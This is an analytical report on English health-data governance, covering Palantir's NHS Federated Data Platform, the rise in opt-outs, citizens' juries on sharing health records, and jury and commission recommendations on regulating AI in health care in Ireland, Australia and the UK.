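In November 2023 NHS England hired a consortium led by Palantir, an American data analytics company, to run the Federated Data Platform, software that connects data that hospitals and regional health boards hold separately. The contract was worth up to £330 million over seven years. Many of the objections concern the supplier. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), by a London GP in training, describes Palantir's work for American immigration enforcement and the Israeli military, and points out that American law could compel the company to hand over NHS data it holds. Palantir replies that it handles patient data only on the NHS's instructions, and credits its software with 117,000 additional operations.

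In a letter to MPs dated 21 August 2026, the health innovation minister, James Frith, said that about 20,000 people opted out when NHS England announced the platform in 2023, and about 60,000 did so in four months of 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). Frith was "concerned about mistrust of Palantir", though he attributed the recent rise to media interest rather than to anything done under the programme.

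The opt-out rate roughly doubled in 2021, to above 5%. It was 2.71% in July 2018, according to official counts reproduced by use MY data, and stayed close to that level through the following winter. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-out, May 2021* (2021) gives 1,650,355 opt-outs, about 2.7% of registered patients, on 1 May 2021, less than two weeks before the government announced the GP plan. Frith was therefore wrong to say that the plan had pushed the rate up from "below 1%", which would have been a more than fivefold increase. His version also leaves out more than a million people who had opted out over care.data and never opted back in.

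He was right that the later rises were small. The opt-out rate was 5.35% in May 2023, according to NHS Digital's *[MI] National Data Opt-out, May 2023* (2023), and 5.62% at the end of May 2026. The 60,000 new opt-outs equal about 0.1% of England's population.

### Whether the opt-out reaches the platform

The government says that none of these opt-outs removes a record from the Federated Data Platform, but its explanations have varied. In November 2023 NHS England first answered "No" on its website to the question of whether patients could opt out of sharing data with the platform, then changed the answer to say that the national opt-out "will always be respected". When a member of the House of Lords asked why, the minister Markham (2023) replied in a written answer, *NHS England*, that officials had refined the text after feedback. Both versions can be true, since NHS England can fully respect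 an opt-out while running a system that the opt-out doesn't cover.

In July 2025 the health minister Smyth (2025) said in a written answer, *NHS*, that the platform used confidential patient information only locally and only for direct care. In February 2026 the government's petition reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Introduce an NHS data opt-out & require a consultation for system expansions*, gave a different reason for one national component, the National Data Integration Tenant. It said the opt-out did not apply there because a legal direction required NHS England to process the data. Two months later Ahmed (2026), answering for the same department in *NHS*, told Parliament that the opt-out did not apply to the platform, but "not because of a direction". He said none of the platform's products needed to apply it. The last two answers may be compatible, since one concerns a component and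 the other the platform's products, but few patients could be expected to work that out.

In June, the National Data Guardian, now Nicola Byrne, published a statement that said the opt-out did not apply because the platform only supported care (National Data Guardian, 2026). In July she removed that passage, saying it was outside the statement's scope and might have caused confusion. The statement was about who could see identifiable information in the National Data Integration Tenant. NHS England had told her that only NHS staff could, but the press then revealed that some contractors could as well. NHS England apologised for the error and maintained that the contractors needed the access. The National Data Guardian has no power to investigate and said she could not verify this.

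Whether the opt-out applies to the platform depends partly on what counts as individual care. Under the opt-out policy, planning local services and managing the NHS count as purposes beyond individual care, and Ali describes the platform as a tool for such planning and operational work. Ministers, however, class its current products as direct care. Even if they are wrong, the opt-out would normally apply only to data that the NHS was using under a section 251 approval.

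The confusion has led GP practices to give patients conflicting advice. In *NHS patients urge GPs to prevent sharing of data with Palantir's platform* (2026), Just Treatment, a group campaigning against the contract, collected surgeries' replies to patients. One surgery said patients could not opt out of the platform at all, another offered the GP-level opt-out, and others recommended the national one.

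### What officials can learn from a misdirected protest

Someone who opts out because of Palantir does not change the company's platform, but does withdraw their record from medical research, which they may well support. Officials can see the number of opt-outs rise, but people do not give a reason when they opt out, so Frith had to infer the motive from the timing and the news coverage.

News coverage of Palantir may be one reason people opt out. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026) reports on a May 2026 survey of 1,279 adults. Among those who remembered news stories about Palantir, 41% said the stories made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said they did not. The same people were evenly split on whether the coverage had made them more supportive of using patient data. This suggests that the coverage makes some people want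 to protect their own records without turning them against data use in general.

The survey is much weaker evidence about people who have already opted out. It found that 27% of respondents believed they had opted out, when the official rate was 5.62%, so at least three-quarters of them were probably mistaken. The survey concluded that opting out reflects caution more than opposition, because 64% of this group were confident in the NHS's data protections, compared with 52% of all respondents. Those figures mostly describe people whose records the NHS is still using. Their mistaken belief that they have already refused is a separate problem for officials.

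In 2026 campaigners also targeted the platform itself. More than 44,000 people filed objections under article 21 of the UK's data protection regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *44,000 object to Palantir’s NHS data platform, the Guardian reports*. An organisation that receives such an objection must stop using the person's data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Objectors name the system and give a reason, and NHS England has said it will respond under data protection law. Patients in the Just Treatment campaign instead wrote to their GPs, asking them to change their data sharing agreements to keep GP records out of the platform. Ali reports that the health charity Medact alleged some regional boards had told analysts to load GP data without practices' explicit consent.

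### The contract and the control of GP records

The first term of Palantir's contract for the Federated Data Platform was due to end in early 2027, and two parliamentary committees pressed ministers to end the contract at that point. The Health and Social Care Committee cited public and professional mistrust and NHS England's admission that it lacked evidence for some of the claimed benefits, according to Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*.

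On 16 November 2026 Frith told MPs that the contract would end in 2029. TNW's *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (2026) reports that the government will start looking for a replacement in the second half of 2027. Frith called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS must avoid depending on a single technology. He did not say whether Palantir could bid again. An independent review of the platform is due to deliver its final report in 2029.

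Before the announcement, the press had reported that a government review found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. The legal campaign group Foxglove replied, in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026), that the contract already obliges the company to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. If so, ministers could have ended the contract in 2027 without an immediate gap in service. The protests may have helped to set an end date, but the reasons Frith gave MPs concerned dependence on a supplier and had little to do with opt-outs.

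The Health Bill of May 2026 could matter more to GPs. Each practice is still the data controller for its patients' records, which is why the letter-writers approached GPs. The bill proposes a Single Patient Record, which would show clinicians and patients a complete history drawn from GP, hospital, mental health and social care records. Ali describes the bill as moving control of records from clinicians to politicians. It was still a proposal when she wrote in October 2026, but if it passes as proposed, a practice could no longer refuse on its patients' behalf.

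The BMA (2026) complained in May that the government had left its GP committee out of discussions about who would have access to the Single Patient Record and for what purposes. The BMA was already urging practices to take collective action over their data sharing agreements, as part of a dispute about the GP contract. Its statement also reminded patients of their right to opt out of secondary uses. The record is meant for direct care, which the national opt-out does not cover.

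## Citizens' juries on sharing health records for research

Officials can learn from citizens' juries why people object to sharing health records and what conditions would satisfy them, which they cannot learn from a count of opt-outs. The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit, developed the method in the 1970s.

### Two juries in Manchester

Tully and other researchers at the University of Manchester held two three-day juries on a scheme that closely resembled care.data. The juries met in January 2016, according to the Jefferson Center's *Health Record Privacy in the UK*, six months before NHS England closed care.data. The researchers asked jurors to suppose that an NHS body wanted to link patients' GP and hospital records, without names, for research and to check the quality of care. They stated in the question that there was a small risk someone could still identify a patient. Jurors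 had to decide whether the body should create the records, what choice patients should have, and who should get access.

The organisers advertised on websites for jobs and research volunteers, emailed community groups and spoke to groups of retired people. Most of the jurors came through a jobs website. The organisers chose 18 people for each jury from 355 eligible applicants, matching the population by gender, age, ethnicity and education. They also matched jurors to a national survey on privacy, in which 52% leaned towards sharing data with an opt-out and 34% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. They excluded health professionals and anyone with a special interest in the subject, and paid everyone who took part. One person left each jury after the first day, so 17 finished on each.

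Both juries heard the same five witnesses. A GP described what records contain, and an official from the Information Commissioner's Office explained the law. A university researcher argued for wider use of records, and the coordinator of medConfidential argued for more patient control. The last witness, an ethicist, gave arguments on both sides. The jurors spent more than half the time in discussion with each other.

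Each juror privately answered the main question at the start and again at the end:

| Should the NHS body create the records? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and it need only publish its plans | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, with an opt-out | 20 | 23 |
| Yes, with an opt-in | 10 | 4 |
| No | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 3 |

The abstract gives slightly different final totals, with 24 jurors for an opt-out, 6 for an opt-in and 3 for publishing only. Either way, the totals don't show that 19 of the 34 jurors changed their answer. Twelve moved towards less patient control and four towards more, while three switched to or from an answer of their own.

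The jurors also voted on parts of the question along the way, and some of those votes differed from their final answers. On the second afternoon, four members of the second jury voted against creating the records at all, but nobody chose "no" in the questionnaire a day later. In the first jury, eight people voted to publish the plans without offering patients any choice, but only two gave that answer at the end. One juror had come to think that few people would use an opt-out but many would be angry if they didn't have one.

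Jurors' most common reason for creating the records was that fuller data would produce more accurate evidence and so better care. Their main worry, shared by many supporters, was not knowing who would regulate the data and decide on access. Those who wanted an opt-out pointed out that people with no strong view would stay in the data, making it more representative. One supporter of an opt-in feared that with an opt-out, organisations "would just brush over it", whereas an opt-in would force them to educate the public. NHS England's handling of the care.data leaflet suggests that this fear was reasonable.

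Opinions on access moved further. At the start, 17 of the 34 jurors would have given the records to NHS staff who decide which services to fund, and by the end 32 would. Support for giving access to a drug company considering research into an untreated genetic disease rose from 12 to 22. Support for giving access to an insurer setting premiums rose only from two to four.

### When companies want the data

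Tully, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Commercial use of health data*, asked two more juries about eight specific projects. They chose 36 people from 694 applicants, 18 each for juries in Manchester and York, and paid each person £400 for four days. The sponsor was Connected Health Cities, a government-funded programme in the north of England that used patient data to improve care and also aimed to help digital health businesses grow. The programme planned to carry out four of the projects. The other four were commercial uses that people were discussing but nobody had started.

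| Proposed use of patient data | Acceptable before (of 36) | Acceptable after (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| NHS staff help paramedics recognise strokes | 30 | 35 |
| University researchers help GPs find frail patients who need more care | 30 | 22 |
| University researchers advise on care for alcohol-related problems | 23 | 29 |
| University researchers forecast demand for emergency departments | 26 | 23 |
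| A drug company studies which diabetes prescriptions work best | 18 | 27 |
| A software company trains a program to help diagnose sepsis | 13 | 30 |
| An app developer designs personal fitness plans | 7 | 2 |
| A health club chain identifies members at risk of a heart attack | 9 | 0 |

The sepsis project is the closest to training AI models. Support for it more than doubled because jurors thought it could save lives, though some feared that software would replace contact between patients and clinicians. Ireland's later citizens' jury on AI in health care discussed the training of AI models directly.

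The health club asked for the least sensitive data, total numbers of patients with no individual records, but all nine jurors who had accepted its request withdrew their support. They could see how the club would gain but not how the public would, and no safeguard made up for that. The York jury objected to "reasons which prioritise generating profit", but accepted that a company might profit from work that mainly helped patients. Safeguards mattered where the public benefit was clear. Twenty-one jurors said they had changed their minds about commercial use, often because they learned how the data would be protected. A few, mainly in York, stayed opposed to any commercial use.

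Support also fell for two of the public-sector projects, for reasons that had little to do with privacy. Jurors doubted that the NHS could afford extra care for the frail patients it identified. Some suspected that forecasts of emergency demand would be used to justify closing departments. Tully and colleagues think some jurors misunderstood how the projects would work, and say they had little chance to correct this because of their rules against influencing the jury. Even so, it seems reasonable for jurors to judge a use of data by what they expect the health service to do with the results.

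### Pandemic data and OpenSAFELY

During the pandemic, the government used temporary legal powers to widen the sharing of patient data, with very little public consultation. A health research partnership in Greater Manchester, the National Data Guardian, and NHSX, which then set digital policy for the NHS, organised three online juries to consider this data sharing between March and May 2021. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports that each jury had 18 members and lasted eight days. One drew people from all over England, one from Greater Manchester and one from Sussex, and 53 of the 54 jurors finished.

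The juries examined three initiatives. The first added more detail to the Summary Care Record, a short version of the GP record that staff elsewhere in the NHS can see. The second, the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, gathered data from many sources for planners, using software from Palantir. The third, OpenSAFELY, allows researchers to analyse GP records without seeing them. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford leads it.

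Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people with asthma were more likely to die of COVID-19. The process has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a program that defines the patients and the analysis, and tests it on made-up records.
2. OpenSAFELY runs the program on real, pseudonymised records inside the data centres of the companies that already store them for GP practices.
3. Trained staff check the resulting tables for small numbers that might identify someone, and release only the tables.
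4. A public log shows what each project has run, and researchers have to publish their code.

In many secure data environments, an approved researcher can look through individual coded records. In OpenSAFELY, a researcher can't browse the records to find a friend by her children's birthdays, and a program written to search for her would leave a trace.

The jurors liked OpenSAFELY best of the three initiatives. Of the jurors, 77% were "very much" in support of the decision to introduce it, compared with 38% for the Data Store. Majorities wanted each initiative to continue for as long as it was useful, from 58% for the Data Store to 87% for OpenSAFELY. Most jurors considered OpenSAFELY the most transparent, trustworthy and secure, and many complained that the other two lacked transparency.

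Laverty, Jones and colleagues studied the jurors' small-group discussions in *The power and promise of transparency* (2024). Jurors wanted to see which organisations handled the data and how the government justified collecting it, but this was difficult because so many organisations were involved. They also distrusted the government's appeals to the greater good, which left people little room to voice concerns. OpenSAFELY's design probably helped, since the records stay where they are and outsiders can inspect what researchers have done with them. But OpenSAFELY also differed from the Data Store in its purpose and who ran it, so the votes can't show how much of the preference was due to the design.

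Bennett Institute (2021) reports that OpenSAFELY's oversight board already included lay members and privacy campaigners, and that its developers welcomed the juries as further public input. Most jurors, however, preferred to have an independent body of experts and lay people decide an initiative's future. Only 6% thought the minister or organisation responsible for the initiative should decide.

### Conditions from two Australian juries

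In *Placing conditions on sharing general practice data for research* (2023), Braunack-Mayer, Green and colleagues asked 20 people in Sydney and 20 in Melbourne a more open question: under what conditions, if any, should researchers use GP data? A market research company recruited the jurors from its online panel. The abstract gives the length as 36 hours over six days, but the published programme adds up to 19.5 hours over four.

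Both juries supported sharing in principle, then wrote 43 recommendations between them. These are some of the main ones:

- Researchers may use GP data under an opt-out, but patients must know about it. Sydney wanted new patients to acknowledge at their first appointment that they can opt out. Melbourne wanted researchers to prove to an ethics committee that patients understand this.
- The research has to improve health or medical practice.
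- Patients can withhold parts of their record (Sydney, by 15 votes to 3, with one unsure).
- An independent body audits security every six months, and researchers preferably work in a secure environment (Melbourne).
- Misuse leads to prosecution or heavy punishment.
- Private companies pay the costs of the data they use (Sydney).

The opt-out was a compromise, because jurors knew that using everyone's records would give better data but thought patients were entitled to refuse. A Sydney juror argued that letting people withhold one sensitive item would stop some of them from opting out altogether.

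One of the Sydney jury's votes is hard to interpret. The jurors voted on whether to refuse data where the only likely benefit was private profit, with one in favour, five against and 13 unsure. Braunack-Mayer and colleagues still describe the jury as allowing private-sector research only for the public good. One juror had said it can be hard to tell whether a project is purely for profit, so the 13 may have doubted that anyone could apply the rule.

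### Where juries agree and disagree

Juries in three countries have supported research on health records, with conditions. Jurors want the research to benefit the public, to know who is using the data and why, and to have independent oversight. Hardly any give companies blanket approval, though most accept profit as a by-product.

Participants agree much less about consent. In British Columbia, many of the 29 participants, but far from all, accepted the use of medical records with an opt-out. Opponents worried that someone could identify individuals, and did not want anyone using their records without their knowledge. In Manchester, half of one jury was briefly willing to give patients no choice.

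Juries have also been divided over the role of government. The British Columbia group wanted independent committees to review research, and most members did not want the government to oversee those committees. A minority argued that an elected government represents the public, and that somebody has to step in if a committee can't agree. Sydney's jury gave the health department a seat on its proposed governance body and wanted the state to prosecute offenders. In Melbourne, jurors who distrusted the government because of its treatment of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples persuaded the rest to record those abuses at the start of their recommendations.

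### How to read a jury's vote

Suppose 60% of a 17-person jury votes for an opt-out. If those 17 were a random sample of the public, the usual 95% margin of error would be roughly:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 17) ≈ 0.23

The margin of error is 23 percentage points in either direction, so support in the whole population could be anywhere between 37% and 83%. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,000 people. Even these figures make the jury look more reliable as a poll than it is, because jurors volunteer and then spend days influencing one another. The two Manchester juries met the same quotas and heard the same witnesses, yet one voted 17 to 0 to create the records and the other 13 to 4.

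McGrail and colleagues also warn against reading much into the British Columbia totals, since some people voted against a statement because they disliked its wording or wanted something stronger.

The jury's reasons and conditions are more useful to an official than its percentages. A survey could have found that people dislike giving data to health clubs, but the jury also showed that removing individual records does not help, because the objection is to the purpose. Whether that reasoning is right does not depend on how many people hold it.

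### Objections to the method

Whoever commissions a jury usually chooses the question, and can choose one that assumes the answer. Data into Action's *Public and Patient Perspectives on Non-Traditional Health Data Uses* (2025) describes an NHS data programme in Cheshire and Merseyside that asked 32 residents which commercial uses would create the most public benefit. It did not ask whether companies should have access, which it "intentionally framed as a fait accompli". These were two-hour discussions, not juries, and the organisers were open about the framing. Earlier events had produced mixed views on commercial access, and they wanted a new conversation. Still, a jury organiser could frame a question the same way and present the answers as support for commercial access.

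Organisers also choose the witnesses. At the commercial-use juries, one of the three witnesses classed as impartial was Tully, who then led public engagement for Connected Health Cities. The programme's director also gave evidence, and both co-wrote the study.

Tully and colleagues accept that almost any design choice could sway a jury, and argue that organisers can limit bias but not eliminate it. Their main safeguard was an independent panel that reviewed the materials and asked for changes. They also brought in a journalist to cross-examine the witness for commercial uses, though some York jurors thought the exchange sounded rehearsed. At the end, 32 of the 36 jurors said the facilitators had not tried to influence them at all.

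Such questionnaires can detect pressure, but jurors cannot easily tell when evidence has been left out. Nearly a third of the Australian jurors who filled in an evaluation said the evidence had omitted important issues, and several wanted to hear more about the risks. Their programme included advocates for health consumers but no privacy campaigner like the one in Manchester. A better reply to the objection is that jurors sometimes go beyond the agenda. Genetic data became a key concern in British Columbia, although neither the information booklet nor the speakers had mentioned it.

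Recruitment is harder to fix, because someone who deeply distrusts the health service may not want to spend a weekend advising it. In British Columbia, only about 3% of the invited households produced an eligible volunteer. The English organisers tried to correct for this by reserving places for sceptics, and eight of the 36 jurors on commercial use had started out unwilling to share their records for research. But a sceptic who applies to join a jury may differ from one who ignores the invitation. At England's current opt-out rate of 5.6%, a typical jury of 17 would include about one person who had opted out. The Sydney jurors said they could not decide for groups who were not present. After the pandemic juries, NIHR ARC Greater Manchester started a follow-up study with marginalised communities.

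Critics can also argue that jurors become more favourable because of what organisers show them. The changes in the Australian juries give some reason to suspect this. Before the juries, 12 of 39 people were willing to share GP data with university researchers, and afterwards 35 were. For researchers in private industry, the number rose from 5 to 18.

However, jurors turned against the health club, the fitness app and the frailty project, and their views on insurers hardly changed. In Australia they became slightly less willing to link health records to criminal justice data, and less confident that their own GP could look after their information. One Manchester juror came to suspect that the jury's real purpose was to make data linkage look legitimate. This suggests that jurors were weighing the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the evidence was fair. Testing that would require a second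 jury with different witnesses. The English researchers ran their juries in pairs, but both juries in a pair heard the same witnesses, which only tests whether different people reach similar conclusions.

Even if the evidence was fair, jurors who have spent days on a subject no longer represent a public that hasn't, as McGrail and colleagues point out. A health service therefore can't treat a jury's approval as a social licence. To earn one, it would have to meet the jury's conditions, and patients would have to be able to see that it had.

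### What changed afterwards

The Manchester juries of 2016 had an influential audience. Dame Fiona Caldicott and the Information Commissioner attended the announcement of the results, according to Digital Health's *Citizens’ juries back opt-out for health data*, and 12 jurors took part in a workshop with policy-makers. In July Caldicott proposed a new opt-out, which most jurors would have wanted. But patients nominally had opt-outs already, so her proposal is weak evidence that the juries influenced her. The version the government adopted in 2018 gives patients less control than those jurors wanted. They had voted on records with names removed, and the national opt-out doesn't cover such records if the NHS classes them as anonymous.

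The juries on commercial use could change less because none of the company projects existed yet. Connected Health Cities acknowledged in its report that some people had legitimate concerns about whether its plans would benefit the public.

The pandemic juries have the clearest recorded link to policymakers. At a workshop on 5 July 2021, NHSX's head of data strategy was due to discuss what the organisation could learn from them, according to the agenda (NIHR ARC Greater Manchester, *Data Sharing in a Pandemic Citizens’ Juries*, 2021). Two weeks later, ministers attached conditions to their plan to collect GP records. Two of these, a secure data environment and a public information campaign, were consistent with what the jurors had said, but ministers were more likely responding to that summer's mass opt-out.

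In April 2022 a government-commissioned review by Ben Goldacre and Jessica Morley cited the juries at length in support of secure platforms. Goldacre directs the Bennett Institute, so the juries influenced national policy mainly through the head of the team whose system they had preferred. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong. Jurors had also wanted an independent body to make decisions, but this proposal made less progress. The National Data Guardian endorsed the idea in her 2021–22 annual report, as described in Computing's *Experts, not MPs, should assess NHS data sharing*, but she can only advise, and NHS England's board still makes the final decisions about its data. On a smaller scale, the advisory board for the Summary Care Record recommended changes to how the NHS tells patients about it, and Greater Manchester used the findings in its publicity campaigns.

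The Australian recommendations of 2023 would require new legislation, which the universities and research bodies behind the juries had no power to pass. In British Columbia, an assistant deputy minister and the health ministry's chief privacy officer heard the conclusions and discussed them with participants, but McGrail and colleagues mention no duty to reply. NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *Public Helps Shape Healthcare Data Decisions* says that the views of 25 jurors will "directly inform" those who run the region's secure data environment, but it also mentions no duty to reply. Local bodies in Cheshire and Merseyside went further by formally adopting a charter in July 2025. It came from a separate assembly of 59 residents, who had met that March to draw up principles for using data and AI.

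The health ministry of New South Wales commissioned a jury of 30 residents to advise on how the state should share health data. The jurors were chosen by lottery after invitations to about 6,000 households, and they met in March 2026. The ministry promised to publish both the recommendations and its response, according to the University of Wollongong's *NSW Data Sharing Jury*. This is the firmest such promise, but it does not commit the ministry to following the recommendations, and the response had not appeared on the project's website by July 2026.

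## Ireland's citizens' jury on AI in health care (2024–2025)

In late 2024 a citizens' jury in Ireland proposed a general rule for training AI on patients' records, whereas the English jurors who accepted a sepsis program were judging one company's project. The Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry (IPPOSI) organised the jury, having already held others on access to health information and on genomics. Research Ireland's *Creating a 'learning' health system* records a public grant of €59,976 for the work. IPPOSI asked the jurors whether Ireland should use more AI in health care, so the rule on training data was one of 25 recommendations.

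### Twenty-four jurors and an 80% rule

*IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that more than 500 people expressed interest in taking part and 371 completed a detailed application. An independent selection process drew 24 of them at random, using census data to reflect the population by gender, age, location, ethnicity and education. The jurors attended six online sessions with witnesses from health care, ethics, technology and patient advocacy. In November they spent a weekend in Tallaght, near Dublin, where they drafted proposals in small groups and revised them as a full jury. They agreed on 19 recommendations that weekend and six more by online vote in December.

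A panel of outside experts oversaw the process. Two panel members were senior officials of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. Their presence put the jury in contact with people who could act on its advice, but it also gave a likely buyer of AI systems a role in overseeing the jury.

Jurors voted on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80% of them chose one of the first three. With all 24 voting, that meant 20 people, so any five jurors could block a proposal. One failed proposal called for an assessment of AI in mental health treatment, according to Silicon Republic's *Citizens’ jury wants an AI healthcare regulator in Ireland* (2025).

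The rule gives the same weight to a juror who can tolerate a proposal as to one who strongly supports it, which favours compromises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten jurors prefer an opt-out, eight prefer an opt-in and six would give patients no right to refuse. No option has a majority, but the opt-out passes by 24 votes to none if the other 14 jurors can accept it. In the Manchester juries of 2016, by contrast, each juror had to pick one option, and about two-thirds picked the opt-out. A pass in Ireland is therefore good evidence that few jurors found a proposal unacceptable, but much weaker evidence that they liked it. According to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), the process also produced a minority report, so some disagreement remained.

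### Automatic enrolment with a right to opt out

RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare* reports that the jurors supported automatically enrolling individuals' health data for training AI, provided that people are clearly informed and can opt out. They also wanted patients to know when AI is involved in their care and, where feasible, to be able to choose care without it.

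Sharing records to train AI and accepting AI in one's own care are two different choices. A woman might let developers train a model on her mammograms but ask for a radiologist to read her next one without AI. Another might keep her records out of the training data but still want the model to check her scan, which would mean relying on records that other patients had supplied.

The jury's other recommendations may explain why so many jurors could accept enrolment by default. They thought AI could relieve pressure on the health system and improve treatment. They wanted public and private patients to have equal access to it, and the benefits to be returned to the public in recognition of the "valuable contribution made to innovation" by sharing health data (O’Keeffe, *AI offers enormous potential benefits in healthcare, leading Cork doctor says*). Together these amount to an exchange in which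 nearly everyone's records are used to train the models and everyone can use the results. If a company trained a model on the whole population's records and only private hospitals could afford it, public patients would have contributed their data and received nothing in return.

### The regulator and the commissioner

The jury wanted a statutory regulator for AI in health care to be set up in 2025. The regulator would license AI systems, set and enforce standards for data governance, publish compliance reports and penalise breaches. Jurors also wanted an independent commissioner to act as a public watchdog and handle complaints. *Calls for a regulator to oversee AI use in healthcare* (Ryan, 2025) reports that the commissioner would also make recommendations on how AI uses individuals' health data.

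The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, exempts some organisations and uses. The jury asked for the Attorney General to advise on further legislation to stop exempt bodies from misusing health data. According to Silicon Republic, juror Kim Lennard wanted a regulator that would hear many points of view before acting on the public's behalf.

It is unclear whether the jurors would still accept automatic enrolment if nobody created these bodies. The jury voted on its recommendations one at a time, so a minister could argue that clear information and an opt-out are the only conditions attached to enrolment. But some jurors may have accepted enrolment only because they expected a regulator. Under the 80% rule, if 22 jurors had accepted enrolment, just three changes of mind would have reduced the number to 19 and defeated it. A second vote, on the assumption that there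 would be no regulator, would settle the matter.

In the meantime, EU data protection law would still protect patients in Ireland, where a national authority enforces it. But England also had such an authority, and HSCIC still failed to apply patients' objections for more than two years. An objection made after an AI model has been trained comes too late to affect it, so someone has to set a deadline for objections and confirm before training starts that the objectors' records have been excluded. If no outside body does this, patients have to take the data holder's word for it. The jury's support for automatic enrolment seems to depend on the safeguards, so a minister who cited it to justify automatic enrolment alone would be claiming an approval that the jurors may not have given.

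### After the open letter

An open letter from the jurors reached the health minister, Jennifer Carroll MacNeill, and the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, on 21 February 2025. In it, the jurors called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, and asked the government to adopt their recommendations. The government does not appear to have published a formal reply.

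It has acted on some of the same subjects. Richard Greene, the HSE's chief clinical information officer and a member of the jury's oversight panel, told O'Keeffe in 2025 that the Department of Health and the HSE had committed to an AI implementation strategy. The HSE was also drafting a framework for adopting AI, and later invited one of the jurors, Artur Banaszkiewicz, to join the working group on it. His invitation is the most direct link between the jury and a later decision, although he also advises a health education company and so brought more to the group than a juror's view.

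In July 2026 the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which sets standards for Irish health and social care, published the country's first national guidance on the safe use of AI in those services (The Irish Times, *Overreliance on AI risks ‘deskilling’ health sector staff, report warns*, 2026). In *AI in healthcare is here to stay*, Flynn (2026), HIQA's director of health information, describes the guidance's aims as accountability, human judgment and person-centred care. The jurors had wanted much the same, but others were asking for similar things. The health minister had asked HIQA for guidance on responsible AI by the time Greene gave his interview, and Ireland's AI Advisory Council had sent the government its own proposals a few days before the jury published its report.

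The following month the government appointed a board for a new AI Office, which will coordinate how Ireland applies the EU's AI rules, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). This partly meets the jury's request, since Greene said jurors wanted their regulator to deal with the AI Act. But the office is not a dedicated health care regulator, and HIQA cannot use guidance to license a product or fine its maker. The government does not appear to have created the commissioner either. The European Health Data Space, an EU law with its own opt-out, will require Ireland to make health data available for secondary use whether or not it builds the safeguards its jurors asked for.

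### Australia's jury on diagnosis

Australian researchers had run a national jury on AI in health care the year before. It addressed the narrower question of under which circumstances, if any, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Australian Healthcare* (Marquardt, 2024) describes 30 participants, recruited by random invitation and paid for their time. People who worked with AI or in clinical jobs could not take part. The jury ran for 18 days in March and April 2023, fifteen online and three in Sydney. Before hearing from experts, jurors had training in critical thinking and in recognising their own biases.

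The jurors wrote 15 recommendations under ten headings. Their first priority was an "overarching, independently governing charter and framework" for AI in health care, and the Irish jurors also put independent oversight near the top of their list. Data governance was another heading, but the organisers had asked about using AI on patients, and using patients' records to build it was a side issue. The Irish jurors were asked a broader question and produced a specific default that a health service could adopt or reject.

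The organisers invited observers from outside agencies, hoping this would give the recommendations more effect. They also concluded that even 18 days had been too short, particularly for settling the wording. A rule on training data needs precise wording to make clear whether "health data" includes a genome and whether "opt out" covers a model that already exists.

### The UK commission and its 44 recommendations

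In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up a commission to advise it on AI. The Health Foundation, a charity, was the commission's research partner. The polling company Ipsos held workshops for the foundation with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that accuracy mattered most to participants. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They valued speed for cutting waiting times, but only once accuracy and human oversight were assured.

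Seventy-eight people is a small sample, but a larger survey found similar priorities. The Health Foundation surveyed 8,000 members of the public in August and September 2025 for *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026). Respondents consistently put safety, human oversight and regulation ahead of speed or convenience, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*. Thirty-eight per cent thought AI would improve the quality of care, and 19% thought it would make care worse.

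The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its 44 recommendations on 10 September. On 6 October the government accepted all of them, as Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports. The Irish jurors had written to ministers from outside government, whereas the UK participants were contributing to a review that the regulator itself had ordered. Several of their wishes have a counterpart in the recommendations:

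| What workshop participants wanted | What the Commission recommended |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of AI tools after deployment | Real-world monitoring throughout a device's life |
| Regulators able to step in when problems emerge | Tougher powers to protect patients |
| Stricter rules for riskier uses | More proportionate regulation |
| Accuracy and oversight before speed | Staged authorisation, with earlier use under close supervision |

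The first two matches are close. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* lists both among the main recommendations, along with public access to safety information. The MHRA has promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should handle changes to AI devices already in use. A full timetable for the 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

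Staged authorisation, in the last row, fits the participants' views less well. It would let the NHS use promising tools earlier, while evidence about them is still being gathered. Close supervision may satisfy people who want human oversight, but the participants saw speed as a benefit that should come after accuracy was established. Whether the policy respects that order depends on how much proof the MHRA requires at the first stage.

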